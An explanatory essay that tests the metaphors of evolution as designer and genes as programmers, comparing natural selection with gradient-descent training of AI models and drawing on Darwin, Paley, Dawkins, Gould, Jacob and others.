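# Evolution as designer and programmer: what the metaphors get right and wrong about learning systems

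## How natural selection and machine training work, and how to test a metaphor

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection in 1858 to explain how populations of living things change and come to fit their surroundings. Biologists and popular writers often describe it in terms of human work, calling evolution a designer, genes programmers, and a body a machine built to a specification. Developers now make artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by training it on data, and people describe that training in similar words and use each process to explain the other. What do people infer when they call evolution a designer or a programmer, and are those inferences correct?

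Someone who hears that evolution designed the human hand may conclude that every bone in it has a purpose, or that something intended the result. These two conclusions need separate evidence, and the word "designed" alone supports neither. Judging such conclusions requires knowing something about how selection and machine training work.

### Natural selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this as the most commonly cited summary of the process. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Those that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more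 (heritability). While all three conditions hold, the population changes. *Natural selection* is the change that follows when individuals vary, offspring inherit the variation, and the variation affects survival or reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls this the "capacious" use of the term because it covers the whole cycle, and calls the use that covers only the differences in survival and reproduction "focused".

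A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without genes or competition. If offspring resembled their parents through culture instead, the population would still evolve. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

Natural selection can happen even without organisms. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0; without it, both took 1.0. At those rates, in 41 minutes with the chemical, the original doubles ten times and the mutant just over twenty, so the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows more than a thousandfold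 without anyone picking out the resistant molecules.

Suppose that types A and B each make up 50% of a population, with relative fitness 1.1 and 0.9. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for calculating a type's share in the next generation, which is to multiply its current share by its fitness and divide by the population's average fitness. The average here is (0.5 × 1.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 1, so A moves to 55% and B to 45%. In the next generation the average is 1.01, so A moves to 0.605 ÷ 1.01, or about 59.9%. After 23 generations A makes up 99% of the population. Each step depends only on the current shares and fitnesses, not on any later state of the population.

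These figures are expected values. In a real population, chance also affects the outcome, especially while a type is rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction. A mutation that produces 5% more surviving offspring therefore disappears about nine times in ten.

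A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions without evolving if two variants hold each other in balance. This is an exception to the general rule in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* that a trait will evolve wherever a later version of the conditions holds. The conditions also require that some variants out-reproduce others but don't specify why, which matters for talk of design because a kennel in which a breeder chooses the parents satisfies them as well as a pack of wild wolves. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) emphasizes that whether selection is blind or guided is a further, important fact about each case.

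### Fitness and inclusive genetic fitness

*Fitness* is the expected number of offspring of a type, usually stated relative to the population average. Strength and health count only so far as they affect reproduction. Because fitness is an expected number, a tree killed by lightning is not for that reason less fit than its neighbours.

Because fitness is measured against the population average, a type's fitness can change even when the type itself does not. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* defines relative fitness as a type's share of the next generation divided by its share of this one, which fixes the population's average at exactly one. In the example above, A's relative fitness falls from 1.1 in the first generation to about 1.09 in the second because A makes up more of the population it is compared with.

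Fitness can also be a different quantity in different models. Smith and colleagues describe a type whose members produce offspring at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1. Each member leaves an average of 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 offspring over its life, and the type grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If both rates double, lifetime offspring are still 2, but the growth rate rises to 0.2, and the faster-living type will spread after a disaster that leaves plenty of room. A claim that evolution "maximises fitness" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which quantity is meant and in what circumstances.

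Counting an individual's own offspring also misses the help it gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. *Inclusive genetic fitness*, an idea from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, includes the individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defines it as the number of offspring the individual would have without any social interactions, plus the individual's effects on everyone's offspring numbers, including its own, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness is 1 to oneself, one-half to full siblings, one-quarter to half-siblings, one-eighth to cousins and 0 to a random member of the population.

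Under Hamilton's rule, a trait for helping relatives spreads when *c* < *br*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. If an animal gives up one offspring and a full sibling raises three more as a result, *br* is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the trait spreads. If the recipient is a half-sibling, *br* is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the trait declines.

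An individual's inclusive fitness excludes the help it receives, because that help already counts for the giver. Fromhage and colleagues have argued that this exclusion leaves the measure unable to explain adaptation, and have proposed a "folk inclusive fitness" that puts received help back in. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition removes only departures from the average social environment, and that the proposed replacement does not by itself predict which way a population will evolve. They call it a useful approximation to say that natural selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximise inclusive fitness. Biologists calculate inclusive fitness, and an ant that feeds its sisters need not represent a coefficient of relatedness or anything else about genes.

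### Training a model

A conventional computer program consists of instructions that a person wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes present-day AI systems as learning from data instead. An AI *model* is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the function, most of which are the strengths of connections between simple units arranged in layers. Developers choose the general structure, the data and the measure of success, and the training procedure then sets the parameters.

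The measure of success is often a *loss*, a number that training lowers and that is larger the worse the model's output. *Gradient descent* is a training method that repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A model with one parameter, *w*, and the loss (*w* − 3)² is enough to show how:

1. Start at *w* = 0, where the loss is 9.
2. Compute the slope of the loss, which is 2(*w* − 3). At *w* = 0 it is −6, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a lower loss.
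3. Multiply the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtract the result from *w*. The new *w* is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76.
4. Repeat. The slope is now −4.8 and the next value of *w* is 1.08.

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after twenty steps *w* is about 2.97. Here we can see from the formula that 3 is the best value and could set *w* to it immediately. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out their best values directly, so the procedure uses the slope at the current values. The selection example is similar in that each generation's shares are calculated from the previous generation's.

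Natural selection and training also differ in ways that matter later in this report. In training, the slope of the loss indicates which way to move every parameter, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would raise fitness. A person also wrote down the loss before training began, but nobody wrote down fitness, and what counts as fit shifts as the population changes.

Language models are usually trained in more than one stage. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next in the text. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad information about language and the world.

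In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training, the model produces its own answers. Human raters or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a calculation is correct, give each answer a number called a *reward*. Training then raises the reward by changing the parameters to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more probable.

"Reward" is a borrowed word that suggests a treat for an animal that has done well. In training, it is a number used to calculate updates to the model's parameters, and the model need not receive it as an input. Calling the number a reward does not settle whether a model trained this way comes to want reward, or anything else.

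### Testing a metaphor

A *metaphor* describes one thing in words that belong to another, without stating which features carry over. For example, when Wild and West analyse offspring that leave their birthplace, they imagine an individual that meant to stay and then had a "change of heart". They immediately add that "The anthropomorphic language here is merely a device." The metaphor does no harm there, because the conclusion follows from the algebra and would hold without the phrase.

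An *analogy* commits its user to more. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike, and notes that people tend to carry inferences from one case to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attract the fluid, so Franklin proposed that they would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. The analogy gave him a reason to investigate, and Darwin claimed no more for his comparison of nature with breeders, which he thought made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree".

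A *formal equivalence* is a proof that two processes obey the same equations under stated assumptions. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant (Ohm's law), and the pressure difference along a pipe carrying an ideal fluid equals the flow times a constant (Poiseuille's law). Anything that follows from the shared equation holds for both, so doubling the flow of charge or water doubles the difference between the two ends. Facts outside the equation do not transfer. Water runs out of a cut pipe, but current does not run out of a cut wire. The same limit applies to the equations that certain models of selection share with certain forms of learning.

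However many similarities we find between two things, we still have to check that they are relevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties when applied to swans as "is congruent with" has when applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly flock together, but these shared properties give us no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

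In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) compare a network's random starting parameters to a pool of variation, and gradient descent to a selective force that amplifies the useful ones. They also note that training, unlike evolution, has no mechanism for regenerating variation on top of what the network has already learned. Their analogy therefore gives reason to expect that useful parameter patterns will stabilise, but not that a trained network will keep producing novelties as a lineage of organisms does.

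The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this kind of check into a general condition. On her account, an argument from analogy fails if the other case lacks an essential property or causal relation of the familiar one. With "designer" and "programmer", the familiar case is a human at work, and people's inferences rely mostly on five features of that human. One example is a programmer who writes payroll software.

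- She has *foresight*, which means choosing a step because of a represented future result and not because of results already obtained. She adds a field for a tax that begins next year.
- She represents the aim. She could write down what the software is for, and she uses that aim to decide what to do.
- She understands the product, and can explain what a given line does and why she put it there.
- She can revise the whole plan, which includes throwing away a version that works and starting again on different lines.
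- She exists apart from the product, and would exist if she had never written it.

We test the metaphor one inference at a time by identifying which of these features the inference relies on. The metaphor clarifies when the thing described has that feature and misleads otherwise.

When someone says that a company designed its language model, a listener may infer that the company could have trained the model on other data, or abandoned it and started again. That inference is correct, because the company has the power to revise its plan. A listener may also infer that the company's engineers can explain what each part of the model does, as the payroll programmer can, and here the metaphor misleads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood, and Erden and Faltings call the structure that a network learns mostly incomprehensible.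 "Designer" is an ordinary and accurate word for the engineers, since they have foresight and an aim and exist apart from the model, but it suggests that they understand the model better than they do.

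## Design without a designer

People inferred a designer from the structure of living things long before anyone described natural selection. The English clergyman William Paley gave the best-known version of this argument in *Natural Theology* (1802), where he imagines finding a watch while crossing a heath. For all he knows, a stone on the heath might have lain there for ever. But the watch has a coiled spring, a chain that carries the spring's force, and wheels that turn a pointer at a steady rate. If these parts were shaped or arranged differently, the pointer would not tell the time. Paley concludes that someone who understood the watch must have made it, and that the same reasoning applies to an eye.

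His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A watch has many parts that together do something useful, and they would not do it if their shapes or order were different.
2. Only a mind that intended the result could have arranged parts in this way.
3. Living things also have parts arranged in this way. For example, a fish's lens is much rounder than a land animal's, because light that arrives through water needs a more curved lens to focus it.
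4. Therefore a mind arranged the parts of living things.

Darwin kept the first and third premises and rejected the second. If natural selection can produce useful arrangements, a useful arrangement does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

Paley thought he had ruled out any such alternative. He imagined a watch with machinery that makes another watch like itself. The parent watch would explain why the new one exists, but not why its parts are so well arranged, just as the stream that turns a mill does not explain who built the mill. He argued that adding more ancestors doesn't help, because each one has the same unexplained arrangement. He allowed that a longer series can help where each term comes closer to some limit, but he saw no such approach in a line of watches that only copy themselves. Living things copy themselves but also meet Lewontin's three conditions, so a line of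 ancestors can begin with a patch of light-sensitive cells and end with an eye.

Flaws in living things don't by themselves refute Paley's argument. He points out that a watch that runs slow still had a maker, and so did a watch with a part whose use nobody can find.

### A metaphor from the breeders

A breeder picks the animals with a quality she wants, breeds from them, and does the same with their young. Darwin gathered much of his evidence from pigeon fanciers, cattle farmers and racehorse owners, and named natural selection by analogy with what they did. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *The trouble with terminology* traces the phrase to the first outline of his theory, in 1842.

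Objections to the phrase "natural selection" began before Darwin published the *Origin of Species* in 1859. The botanist Asa Gray complained in 1857 that the phrase made selection sound like an agent. Darwin answered that he used it as a geologist uses "denudation", the wearing away of land, and that without it he would have to keep repeating a formula of more than fifty words. After the book came out, Henry Holland wrote that a reader could take natural selection for a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will. Darwin admitted to the geologist Charles Lyell in 1860 that it was probably a "bad term", but he thought changing it would only add to the confusion.

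Darwin defended the phrase "natural selection" in the third edition of the *Origin* in 1861. He conceded that it was a misnomer if taken literally, but he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements even though an acid does not elect the base it combines with. Nobody objected, he added, when an author wrote that gravity rules the planets. By "Nature" he meant only the combined action of many natural laws. Darwin Online, which records his changes between editions, shows that by 1869 he had replaced "misnomer" with the blunter "false term".

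The comparison with gravity is weaker than Darwin suggested. Few people who hear that gravity rules the planets conclude that it has intentions, but Darwin's readers had two reasons to infer that someone does the selecting. The word "selection" came from breeding, in which a person does choose, and Darwin used it to explain organisms that look as if someone had made them.

In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, Wallace gave more examples of readers who had done so. An anonymous reviewer had said Darwin failed to see that natural selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to watch over it. The French writer Paul Janet, as Wallace understood him, held that it needs thought and direction. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with breeders, and Darwin's habit of writing about Nature as a person. He urged Darwin to adopt "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher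 Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864. He also thought "selection" misdescribed the process, since nature mostly exterminates the worst variants rather than picking out the best.

Wallace also noticed that Darwin sometimes used "natural selection" in a "focused" sense, for the preservation of favourable variations, and sometimes in a "capacious" sense, for the resulting change. Darwin replied on 5 July and called this criticism "unanswerable". He also praised Spencer's phrase, but objected that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb, and he thought the old term had spread too widely to withdraw. In the fifth edition he put both phrases in the heading of his fourth chapter.

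Spencer's phrase did not suggest a chooser, but it soon caused a new problem because it suggested that the survivors deserved to win. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* describes how James Martineau took it to mean "survival of the better", and how others have taken it to mean survival of the strongest or healthiest.

### Fitted parts and advance plans

Much of this confusion comes from two senses of "design". The word can mean that a thing's parts suit a function, which we can check by examining the thing, or that someone planned it in advance, which is a fact about its history. Paley's second premise is that we never find parts suited to a function unless someone planned them.

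In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) argues that natural selection produces design without a designer. He calls selection "blind" because it does not see ahead and has no purpose in view. In the chapter "Good design", he counts an organ as well designed if it has features that a knowledgeable engineer might have built into it for some sensible purpose, such as flying or seeing, so an organ can be well designed even if no engineer built it.

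His main example is the sonar of bats, which find insects in the dark by listening for the echoes of their own cries. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so an insect twice as far away returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong. The bat therefore needs a very loud cry and a very sensitive ear, which the cry could damage. Radar engineers in the Second World War faced the same problem and disconnected the receiver during each outgoing pulse. Some bats have muscles that damp the small bones in their ears just before each cry and then relax in time for the echo. One kind, *Tadarida*, can do this 50 times a second.

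Thinking like an engineer helps a biologist find out how bat sonar works, but it can also suggest the wrong function. Many bats make cries that fall in pitch, like the pulses of "chirp radar". Radar engineers use the change in pitch to tell an echo from the pulse that caused it. Dawkins reports that bats seem to use it mainly to tell echoes from one another, since when two echoes arrive together, the higher-pitched one comes from the more distant object.

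Dawkins also wrote a computer program to show how much blind steps can achieve when each one builds on the last. The program had to produce a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, a random attempt has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of producing it. The program instead copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and then repeated the process with that copy. In one run it finished after 43 generations. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it compared every string with a distant target, which natural selection does not have.

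The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there could be a reason for a trait even if nobody planned it. One of his examples is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know this, and neither did anyone else until a naturalist worked it out. Dennett called such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains the behaviour because chicks that pushed out the eggs in earlier generations got more food and left more descendants, so the behaviour spread. A biologist can therefore properly ask what the behaviour is for without supposing that anyone had the answer in mind.

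Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, says in *Evolution As Alien God* that people who recite that evolution has no mind still picture a helpful spirit that works to improve each species. His remedy is to ask what sort of god evolution would be if it were one. In *An Alien God*, he points out that foxes seem built to catch rabbits and rabbits seem built to escape foxes. This conflict is puzzling if one designer made both animals, since nobody designs a toaster oven with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. But we should expect the conflict if selection acts separately in each population.

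He applies the same reasoning to kindness. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. A gene that made their deaths painless would not spread, because it would not increase their number of offspring. Similarly, genes for better rattles spread only if they leave more copies of themselves among rattlesnakes, so rattlesnakes do not have rattles in order to warn us.

Yudkowsky ends by comparing evolution to a "blind idiot God". The image removes the benevolence and wisdom that people expect of a designer, but it still suggests a single being behind everything. His own example of the fox and the rabbit contradicts that. It is more useful to ask, as he also does, which genes leave more copies, and in which population.

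### Looking for foresight in anatomy

If selection lacks foresight, we should find structures that a planner would have arranged differently. A common example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box. On the left side, it runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and comes back up. According to McGill University, the detour is about 10 centimetres in humans, and the nerve is close to 5 metres long in large giraffes.

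Wedel (2012), in *A monument of inefficiency*, explains that the nerve forms in the embryo before the growing neck separates the future larynx from the arteries near the heart. The nerve already passes behind one of these arteries, so as the neck lengthens, the artery holds the loop down in the chest. All living four-limbed vertebrates have this arrangement, and Wedel infers that the long-necked sauropod dinosaurs had it too. In a sauropod with a 14-metre neck, the nerve cells would have been at least 28 metres long.

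Someone planning a giraffe could have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery before lengthening the neck. Natural selection lengthened the neck gradually, and each small increase required only a slightly longer nerve, which probably did little harm. Rerouting the nerve would have required changing an early stage of the embryo, and a partial change would probably not have helped.

The detour may not be entirely wasteful. Wedel points out that the nerve also sends branches to the oesophagus and trachea, which run down the neck. But those branches don't explain why the fibres that serve the larynx go to the chest first. Another nerve, the superior laryngeal, leaves the same trunk high in the neck and reaches the larynx by a much shorter route.

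Because Paley allowed for imperfect work, the strongest evidence is the pattern across species. Wedel (2016) shows the same loop in frogs, which have hardly any neck. If animals inherit their anatomy from common ancestors with small changes, frogs and giraffes should share the loop. A designer who planned each animal separately would have had no reason to give it to both.

In the vertebrate retina, the light-sensitive cells lie behind other nerve cells and face away from the light. The fibres that carry signals to the brain start at the front and leave through the retina, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's light-sensitive cells face the light, and its eye has no such blind spot. Yudkowsky argues that selection cannot easily turn the vertebrate retina round, because an animal with reversed cells and unchanged wiring would be blind.

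Some researchers deny that the retina is a mistake. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the inverted arrangement offers many benefits. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes an optical model in which funnel-shaped glial cells carry light past the nerve cells to the receptors. *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* (2018) reports glial cells with the properties of optical fibres at the centre of the monkey retina, where vision is sharpest.

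On the other side, The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) points to the reflective layer behind the retina that makes a cat's eyes shine, which sends light back through the receptors so they have a second chance to detect it. The layer has evolved dozens of times among vertebrates, which the blog takes as evidence that it makes up for the backward retina. But a mirror would help any animal that sees in dim light. To show that it compensates for the inversion, one would need to compare how often mirrors evolved in animals with backward retinas and in animals whose receptors face the light.

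These findings count against calling the retina simply stupid, but they don't show foresight. Baden and Nilsson suggest that vertebrates might never have gained the benefits if their eyes had started the other way round. If so, the arrangement came first and the benefits followed. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) explores whether the inversion was unavoidable given how early eyes formed, which would also explain it without a plan.

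The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to "tinkering" in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). Unlike an engineer, who works from a plan with materials and tools suited to the job, a tinkerer uses whatever is lying around. In Jacob's example, some fish in water with little oxygen swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet, and an enlarged pocket of that wall became a lung. *Paleomimetics* quotes the philosopher Telmo Pievani, who similarly likens evolution to a craftsman who transforms the material available.

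"Tinkerer" is a better word than "engineer" because it doesn't suggest that selection can throw away the old plan and start again. But it still suggests a little foresight, because a tinkerer picks up a piece of pipe after imagining what he could do with it. Selection has no foresight, so the possibility of a future lung played no part in preserving the pocket in a fish's gullet.

### Does every trait have a purpose?

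If biologists can find a benefit even in a backward retina, they might be able to find one in anything. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome set on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches. These spaces are a by-product of the arches and the dome, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the arches were there to make room for the mosaics.

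Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. They said these biologists divide an animal into separate traits and propose a use for each one. When one proposal fails, the biologists try another and never consider that the trait might have no use. The human chin, for example, may simply result from two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. Traits can also spread by chance, or persist because embryos cannot easily develop in any other way. A trait's present use, like the mosaics, may have nothing to do with why the trait first appeared.

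Defenders of adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by their usefulness, reply that they can test their explanations. John Maynard Smith argued in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978) that a model of the best possible behaviour tests particular assumptions about what the animal gains and what limits it, not whether animals are perfect. The biologist Geoff Parker tested such a model on dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another mate. Parker used measurements of these gains and delays to calculate that the best duration was about 41 minutes. The flies took about 36. A duration of five minutes or two hours would have been evidence against the explanation.

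This is a good reply when someone can measure the costs and benefits, as Parker did. It doesn't help with the chin until someone proposes a use for it that could turn out to be wrong. Dennett argued instead that builders had other ways to fill the space under a dome, so the spandrels were partly a matter of choice. He may be right about the architecture, but that wouldn't show that every trait is useful. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is important, but disagreed with others about how much evidence a claim of usefulness needs. Someone who hears that evolution designed the hand might look for the use of each bone, but may not find one.

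### Can a mindless process design?

Sharlow argues in *What's Really Wrong with the Argument from Design?* that the design in living things is real, whereas Dawkins calls it an illusion. A human brain can design a watch even though none of its cells or molecules plans anything. So we can't deny that evolution designs things merely because it consists of mindless steps, since the same reasoning would imply that watchmakers don't design anything either.

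Sharlow responds in a similar way to the objections that evolution has no outside maker and no purpose. He points out that a mathematician who devises a theory also reorganises her own brain from within. A child may also draw with no aim in mind, and we still call the result a design. He thinks we must judge design by the product, because people knew that sculptors designed statues long before anyone knew how brains work. On his view, Paley was right to see real design in nature but wrong to assume that the designer had to be outside it. Sharlow presents this as a philosophical interpretation that no experiment could test.

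He is right that having mindless parts doesn't settle whether a process is a designer. But the parts of a brain and the steps of evolution are organised differently. A watchmaker can picture a gear that doesn't exist yet, see that it would jam, and change it before cutting any metal. Natural selection can act on a variant's effects on reproduction only after the variant exists in a living animal. Judging only by the finished product hides this difference, because both processes can produce something that works.

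The child's drawing doesn't help Sharlow much either. It shows that people sometimes use "design" for things made without a purpose, but a drawing needn't have parts that fit a function, and Paley inferred a designer from parts that do. Dennett, who also thought the designs in nature are real, kept the two senses apart by insisting that nobody had represented the reasons for those designs. We can say that evolution designed the giraffe's throat if we mean that its parts work together, but that doesn't imply that anyone considered a shorter route for the nerve.

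## Genes as programmers and genomes as programs

A programmer writes instructions beforehand and leaves a machine to follow them. Dawkins had this in mind when he wrote "Genes are master programmers, and they are programming for their lives" in the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Out of context the sentence may look like a flourish, but it sums up an argument about speed:

1. Genes affect a body by controlling which proteins its cells make. This is slow, and building an embryo this way can take months.
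2. Behaviour has to be fast. When an owl swoops, a mouse has a fraction of a second to move.
3. Genes therefore can't steer an animal from moment to moment. They can influence what it does only by building its nervous system in advance.
4. An animal may meet too many different situations for its genes to supply a response to each one, so its nervous system must work by general rules.

Dawkins explains the delay using the plot of *A for Andromeda*, a novel by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light years away wants to influence other worlds, but a question and its answer would take 400 years, so conversation is useless. The Andromedans instead broadcast instructions for a computer. People on Earth build it, and it then acts for the Andromedans without consulting them.

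He uses a chess program to explain why general rules are needed. The programmer can't help once a match begins, and nobody can store a good reply to every possible position, so she supplies the rules of the game and some advice beforehand, such as to keep the king guarded.

This is a good argument, and birds provide examples. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) describes young cowbirds, which grow up in the nests of other species and then seek out other cowbirds, although they have never seen one. A newly hatched goose uses a much more general rule and accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. That object is usually a goose, but a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person. If genes can only prepare an animal in advance, we should expect mistakes like this in situations its ancestors rarely met.

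Dawkins goes too far when he says that genes "sit passively" inside the body once they have built it, because they go on affecting the animal throughout its life. Nerve cells switch some genes on within minutes of a burst of activity. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, describes the genome as a sensitive system that regulates protein production in response to constantly changing signals. The argument still holds, though, because a response that takes minutes is far too slow to help an animal escape an owl.

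### Who does the programming?

Dawkins casts the gene as the programmer, while other writers give that role to natural selection. *The “Genetic Program”* (Peluffo, 2015), for example, describes the history of an organism's program as its "writing by evolution". Neither the gene nor natural selection has much in common with a programmer who writes payroll software.

Dawkins says that polar bear genes can safely predict a cold future for the bear they are building. He adds that they don't think at all, and that they build a thick coat because they did so successfully in earlier bodies. A gene has no foresight, no representation of a goal and no understanding of bears, and it can't withdraw a coat that turns out to be too warm. It exists apart from any one bear in the sense that copies of it outlast the bear, but every copy depends on an animal's cells to copy it again.

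Natural selection can change the instructions over many generations, which no single gene can do. But it can't start over from scratch, as the giraffe's nerve shows. Selection consists of some living things leaving more offspring than others, so it doesn't exist apart from them.

Jacob, who compared evolution to tinkering, had earlier called the genetic message "a text without an author". Peluffo recounts that he imagined a proofreader who had been correcting this text for more than two billion years. But a proofreader has to know what the text ought to say, and selection involves no correct version to compare it with. Versions that do badly simply leave fewer copies.

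In *Deep Commonalities Between Life and Mind*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2006) thinks we might literally say that genes know and try things, if "knowing" means storing usable information and "trying" means a feedback loop in which the effects of one action adjust the next. For genes, the actions are their effects on bodies and the adjustment is the number of descendants. Even on this definition, a line of copies spread over many generations does the trying, so a gene inside a living bear isn't necessarily trying to do anything. Pinker also warns against confusing the goals of genes with those of the person who carries them.

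The programmer metaphor is useful for explaining that genes, like a programmer, can't intervene while the program runs. It is much less useful for explaining how the program came to exist.

### The genome as a program

A separate claim is that DNA is the program. A programmer who writes payroll software isn't part of that software, but anyone who accepts both this claim and the claim that genes are programmers has to treat the same molecule as programmer and program.

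Biologists usually trace the idea of a genetic program to two 1961 papers, one by Mayr and the other by Jacob and the biochemist Jacques Monod. According to Peluffo, neither paper contains the exact phrase "genetic program".

Mayr wanted to explain how an animal can act for a purpose without a vital force. His example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air set it off. He called these the "proximate" causes. The "ultimate" causes were that an insect-eating bird would starve there in winter, and that its ancestors had evolved a response to the signs of autumn. In his view, the warbler acts purposefully because its DNA has programmed it, much as a programmed computer responds appropriately to its inputs. He denied that historical processes can act purposefully, so his version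 of the metaphor does not attribute a purpose to natural selection.

Jacob and Monod found that some genes in bacteria control whether other genes are active. They concluded that the genome contains "a series of blue-prints", a "co-ordinated program of protein synthesis" and the means to control how the cell carries it out. So their program was only part of the genome. The historian Michel Morange has suggested that they may have meant a schedule of events, as in a conference programme, rather than computer software.

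Later claims were bolder. In 1982 Mayr wrote that genetic programs control "all manifestations of development and life". Jacob was more cautious. When a television interviewer suggested in 1979 that our whole life is written in our genes, he answered that the program makes sure that people have human children and flies have flies, but does not fix anyone's intellectual qualities. He said that dividing a person's intellectual performance into nature and nurture was like dividing Romeo's love for Juliet that way. He also admitted that nobody had any idea what language the program was in.

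Dawkins later insisted that the description was literal. In a passage of *The Blind Watchmaker* quoted in Today in Science History's *Richard Dawkins Quotes on Gene*, he watches a willow shed its seeds and says it is raining programs. "That is not a metaphor, it is the plain truth", he writes, as plain as if it were raining floppy discs. He is right that DNA, like a disc, stores information in a sequence of distinct units. But a disc can hold a list of names or a photograph as well as a program, so we can't tell from this likeness which of them DNA resembles.

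### What kind of program?

Keller argued in 2000 that we could just as well call the cell the program and DNA the data. *Biophysics and systems biology* likewise treats DNA as a database, because much of the logic of a living system lies outside it. To keep the program metaphor, we would have to say the program is partly in the DNA and partly in the rest of the organism.

Susan Oyama, who writes on the philosophy of biology, objected that describing the genome as a program leaves out the environment. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines a hatchling's sex. Her objection is a good one against the idea that DNA settles everything in advance, but it is weaker against programs in general, since a program can take temperature as an input.

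In 1990, the biologist Fred Nijhout set out two conditions that gene activity must meet to count as a program. First, a gene or its product must be enough to cause a process, and the process must not affect the gene. Second, the program must contain the order of events. Gene activity in an embryo meets neither condition, because cells switch genes on and off in response to one another, and the order of events results from these interactions.

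The philosopher Brett Calcott (2020), in *A Roomful of Robovacs*, replies that many ordinary programs fail Nijhout's test too. Nijhout seems to have had in mind a batch program, which takes data, works through a series of steps and delivers a result. A word processor, by contrast, waits for the user to type, format or save, and what it shows on the screen affects what the user does next, so the software doesn't specify the order of these events.

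A word processor needs an intelligent user, so Calcott turns to robot vacuum cleaners. The robot's program contains responses to events such as bumping into a chair, but no map of the house. Its path depends on the layout of the room and its own earlier moves. When several robots share a room, they also respond to each other. Similarly, he argues, nearly every cell in an embryo has a copy of the same DNA and responds mainly to neighbouring cells. Changing the DNA changes what the cells do together, but nobody could read the shape of the body from the DNA the way they could read the shape of a house from a plan.

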